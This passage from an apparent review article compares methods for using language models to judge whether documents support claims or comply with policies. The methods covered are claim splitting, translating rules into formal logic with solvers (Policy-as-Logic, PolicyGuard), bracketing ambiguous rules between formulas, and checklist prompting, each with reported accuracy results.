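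Their results mostly fit this. On claims from Wikipedia, one way of splitting claims raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak judge, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered the stronger MiniCheck 7B's from 80.0% to 71.1%. In another test, they combined up to nine statements into one claim. Splitting a single statement into nine parts lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.85, while splitting nine combined statements into six parts raised it from 0.62 to 0.73.

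*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting a claim into parts and requiring the document to support every part barely changed GPT-4's average balanced accuracy, which went from 75.3% to 75.6%. It also doubled the cost.

More recent evidence suggests that what to split depends on the question. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite as judges of answers to questions. On two datasets where a good answer had to be complete, all three models did better when they judged the answer as a whole than when they split it. On one of these datasets, splitting the reference text and checking whether the answer covered each piece raised accuracy by a further 12.5 to 21.3 points. By the same logic, a regulator checking whether a privacy policy includes everything the law requires should split the law's requirements and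 look for each one in the policy.

Splitting can also distract a model that already reasons at length. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting lowered accuracy on numerical claims, mainly because some sub-questions drew the model's reasoning towards side issues.

### Translating the policy into logic

A more ambitious approach takes the final decision away from the language model. PolicyLR's table of true and false statements was an early step toward this. Newer systems also translate the rules into formal logic.

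In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy once into a program of rules, including defaults that hold unless an exception applies. For each question, a smaller model that never saw the policy extracted the facts the program needed, such as the weight of a bag. Logic software called a solver then worked out what followed from the rules and those facts.

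They compared this with giving the model the policy and asking for the answer directly. These are the accuracies of the largest and smallest models they tested, using the better of the two direct prompts where there were two:

| Policy | GPT-OSS 120B, direct | GPT-OSS 120B, logic | Granite 8B, direct | Granite 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 10% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
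| Basketball trades | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

Logic helped with the first three policies, which depend on objective facts and calculations. It also kept answers fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, and it used about a tenth as many tokens per baggage-fee question.

The comparison may overstate how much the logic helps, though. On those three policies, the direct answers averaged only 25 to 67 tokens, depending on the policy and the prompt, which leaves little room for a written calculation. The models might have done better if they had written out their work.

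Using a logic solver made almost no difference on workplace conduct. Nair and colleagues attribute this to errors in extracting the facts. For instance, the language model has to judge whether a message is harassment before the solver can start. The conduct rules were also simple, and direct prompting was already right about 95% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

The tax results suggest another problem, that the translated program was missing rules or had them wrong. All four models the researchers tested scored 31% with logic, from the smallest to the largest. The larger models should have done better if fact extraction were the main obstacle. The researchers also acknowledge gaps in some of their programs. An error in the program affects every question that depends on it, and asking again won't reveal it.

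Translation can also force a choice between readings. For 94 of the 300 baggage questions, the program allowed more than one answer because the policy didn't specify which bag traveled free. The researchers told the solver to choose the cheapest option, which is a sensible reading but not one the airline had specified.

### Checking confidentiality agreements

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) applied a similar method to contracts. It checked five real non-disclosure agreements against each of 95 guidelines that a company uses to review them, making 475 decisions. One rule in the style of these guidelines flags an agreement that treats oral information as confidential without requiring written confirmation. PolicyGuard turns a rule like this into a formula and a few narrow questions, such as whether the definition of confidential information includes oral information. A language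 model answers the questions from retrieved clauses, and a solver applies the formula.

With GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard averaged an F1 of 73.7 for finding breaches, compared with 42.2 to 42.9 for four ways of prompting the same model directly. The direct prompts raised too many false alarms. On one agreement, PolicyGuard and the best direct prompt both caught 96% of the breaches, but 76% of PolicyGuard's warnings were right, compared with only 31% of the direct prompt's. If the claim is "this agreement complies with the guideline", each false alarm is a false rejection, so PolicyGuard's narrow questions made the judge less strict without causing it to miss more breaches.

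Showing GPT-4.1 only the most relevant clauses didn't help, which suggests that finding the text wasn't the main difficulty. Adding PolicyGuard's clearer, rewritten rules to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, and the full system reached 93.4%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore required no formal logic.

A stronger model also closed most of the gap. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the agreements, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 65.4 using the original guidelines, while PolicyGuard had 70.8 using the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their accuracies were 85.0% and 87.1%, a difference of about three decisions out of 160. PolicyGuard's consistency may be a more lasting advantage. Over ten runs, it gave the same answer every time on 97% of the 475 decisions.

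PolicyGuard can still miss cues because it checks for safeguards only in the clauses it has retrieved. It could flag an agreement as not requiring written confirmation when the requirement is in a clause it didn't retrieve. The test also covered only one company's guidelines.

### What gets lost in translation

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, translated four documents, including parts of the EU AI Act and a US health privacy rule, into structured rules that software can use. They list the failures that kept recurring:

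- The model dropped or softened a qualifier.
- It applied a rule to the wrong people or situations, because the words that set its scope were elsewhere in the document.
- It mishandled nested exceptions and negations.
- It missed a condition that the passage only implied.
- It blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall".

Many of these errors are the missed cues and invalid inferences described in earlier sections, but here they become part of the rules. A model that reads "may" as "shall" in an ordinary prompt gets one verdict wrong. If it makes the same mistake when translating a policy into rules, the mistake affects every case the rule applies to.

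The system produced a matching rule for only 55% of the EU AI Act passages in which people had found one, and for 71% to 76% of those in the other documents. These figures are less impressive than the close match the researchers report. GPT-5 mini did better in a separate test, at about 93%. Even a matching rule can have the wrong exceptions or conditions, so someone has to compare the translation with the original.

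### Bracketing an ambiguous rule

When a rule is ambiguous, any single formula may be the wrong one. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, avoid choosing one by placing the rule between two formulas:

stronger formula ⇒ the rule ⇒ weaker formula.

Anything that satisfies the stronger formula satisfies the rule, and anything that violates the weaker one violates the rule. For the example rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," a language model proposes several formal versions. One requires a security certificate and a signed token showing that the sender may make payments, another requires only the certificate, and the weakest requires valid credentials of any kind.

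Suppose the service has to check that each sender is allowed to make payments. The certificate and token together are then enough, so requiring both can serve as the stronger formula. Valid credentials are necessary but may not be enough, so requiring them can serve as the weaker one. A system that accepts certificates without tokens meets only the weaker formula, and its status depends on what "authenticated" means. A judge can answer "supported" if the system meets the stronger formula, "contradicted" if it fails the weaker one, and "not settled" if it meets only the weaker one. Using two formulas also shows where the rule is ambiguous, which redrafting it until judges agree can hide.

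To find the bracket, a solver first arranges the candidates from strongest to weakest. The search for the stronger formula starts with the strongest candidate and moves one step at a time towards weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges only whether the extra cases that the next candidate allows would still satisfy the rule. A wrong "no" stops the search early and leaves the formula stricter than necessary but still safe, whereas a wrong "yes" may let violations through.

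On 20 security rules from Amazon Web Services, experts judged every chosen formula safe. Choosing the most common formula was unsafe in five cases. Asking the same model about each candidate separately was also unsafe in five cases, and in six others it rejected every candidate. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and the researchers found at least three unsafe choices among 152 further rules. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model's "yes" answers are always correct, and each of those answers is itself a judgement about entailment.

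### Reading like an exam candidate

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, offer a much simpler method, based on how students answer true-or-false questions about a text. The model splits the claim into elementary facts and then checks, for each fact:

1. whether the document mentions the things the fact is about
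2. whether it supports how the fact describes them
3. whether it explicitly states the relation between them
4. whether anything still unverified can be inferred

The last check guards against overly literal reading. One text says that ice can change into water and water into vapor, "and vice versa". It never says that vapor can change into ice, but a reader can infer it.

With this prompt, Qwen3 30B had an average balanced accuracy of 78.0% on one collection of datasets and 76.3% on LLM-AggreFact, where GPT-4o scored 75.9% with a direct prompt. The prompted Qwen3 30B was also more accurate on both than a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, and it used about 90% fewer tokens on the first collection and 82% fewer on LLM-AggreFact.

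Splitting accounted for only part of the improvement. Asking for a verdict with neither splitting nor the checklist gave 74.8% and 74.7%. The checklist alone gave 76.2% and 76.0%, so it provided most of the improvement on LLM-AggreFact. Putting both steps into one prompt gave 72.3% and 74.4%, slightly worse than asking for a verdict directly. Ye and colleagues also found that the model was still sometimes too strict about small differences in wording, mostly in the last two checks.

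### When to split

For an ordinary claim about a single document, the evidence favors giving a strong model the whole text, perhaps with a short checklist. Splitting the judgement costs more, adds new ways to go wrong, and either helps strong models only a little or makes them worse. It is more useful when the judge is a small, cheap model and the claim has many parts, or when someone needs to know which part failed.

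Formal logic makes most sense when an organization applies the same rules to many cases and the rules depend on facts that a model can extract reliably. The organization can then check its translation of the rules into logic once and reuse it for all those cases. Formal logic helps much less with a rule that depends on what is "reasonable", because a model or a person still has to decide what is reasonable.

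None of these studies compared splitting with the best current models on contracts of a hundred pages or more, where the balance of benefits and drawbacks could be different. One inexpensive compromise would be to judge every claim whole and split only the rejected ones. A reviewer could then see whether the rejection came from a missing promise or a trivial difference in wording, but this would not catch false acceptances.
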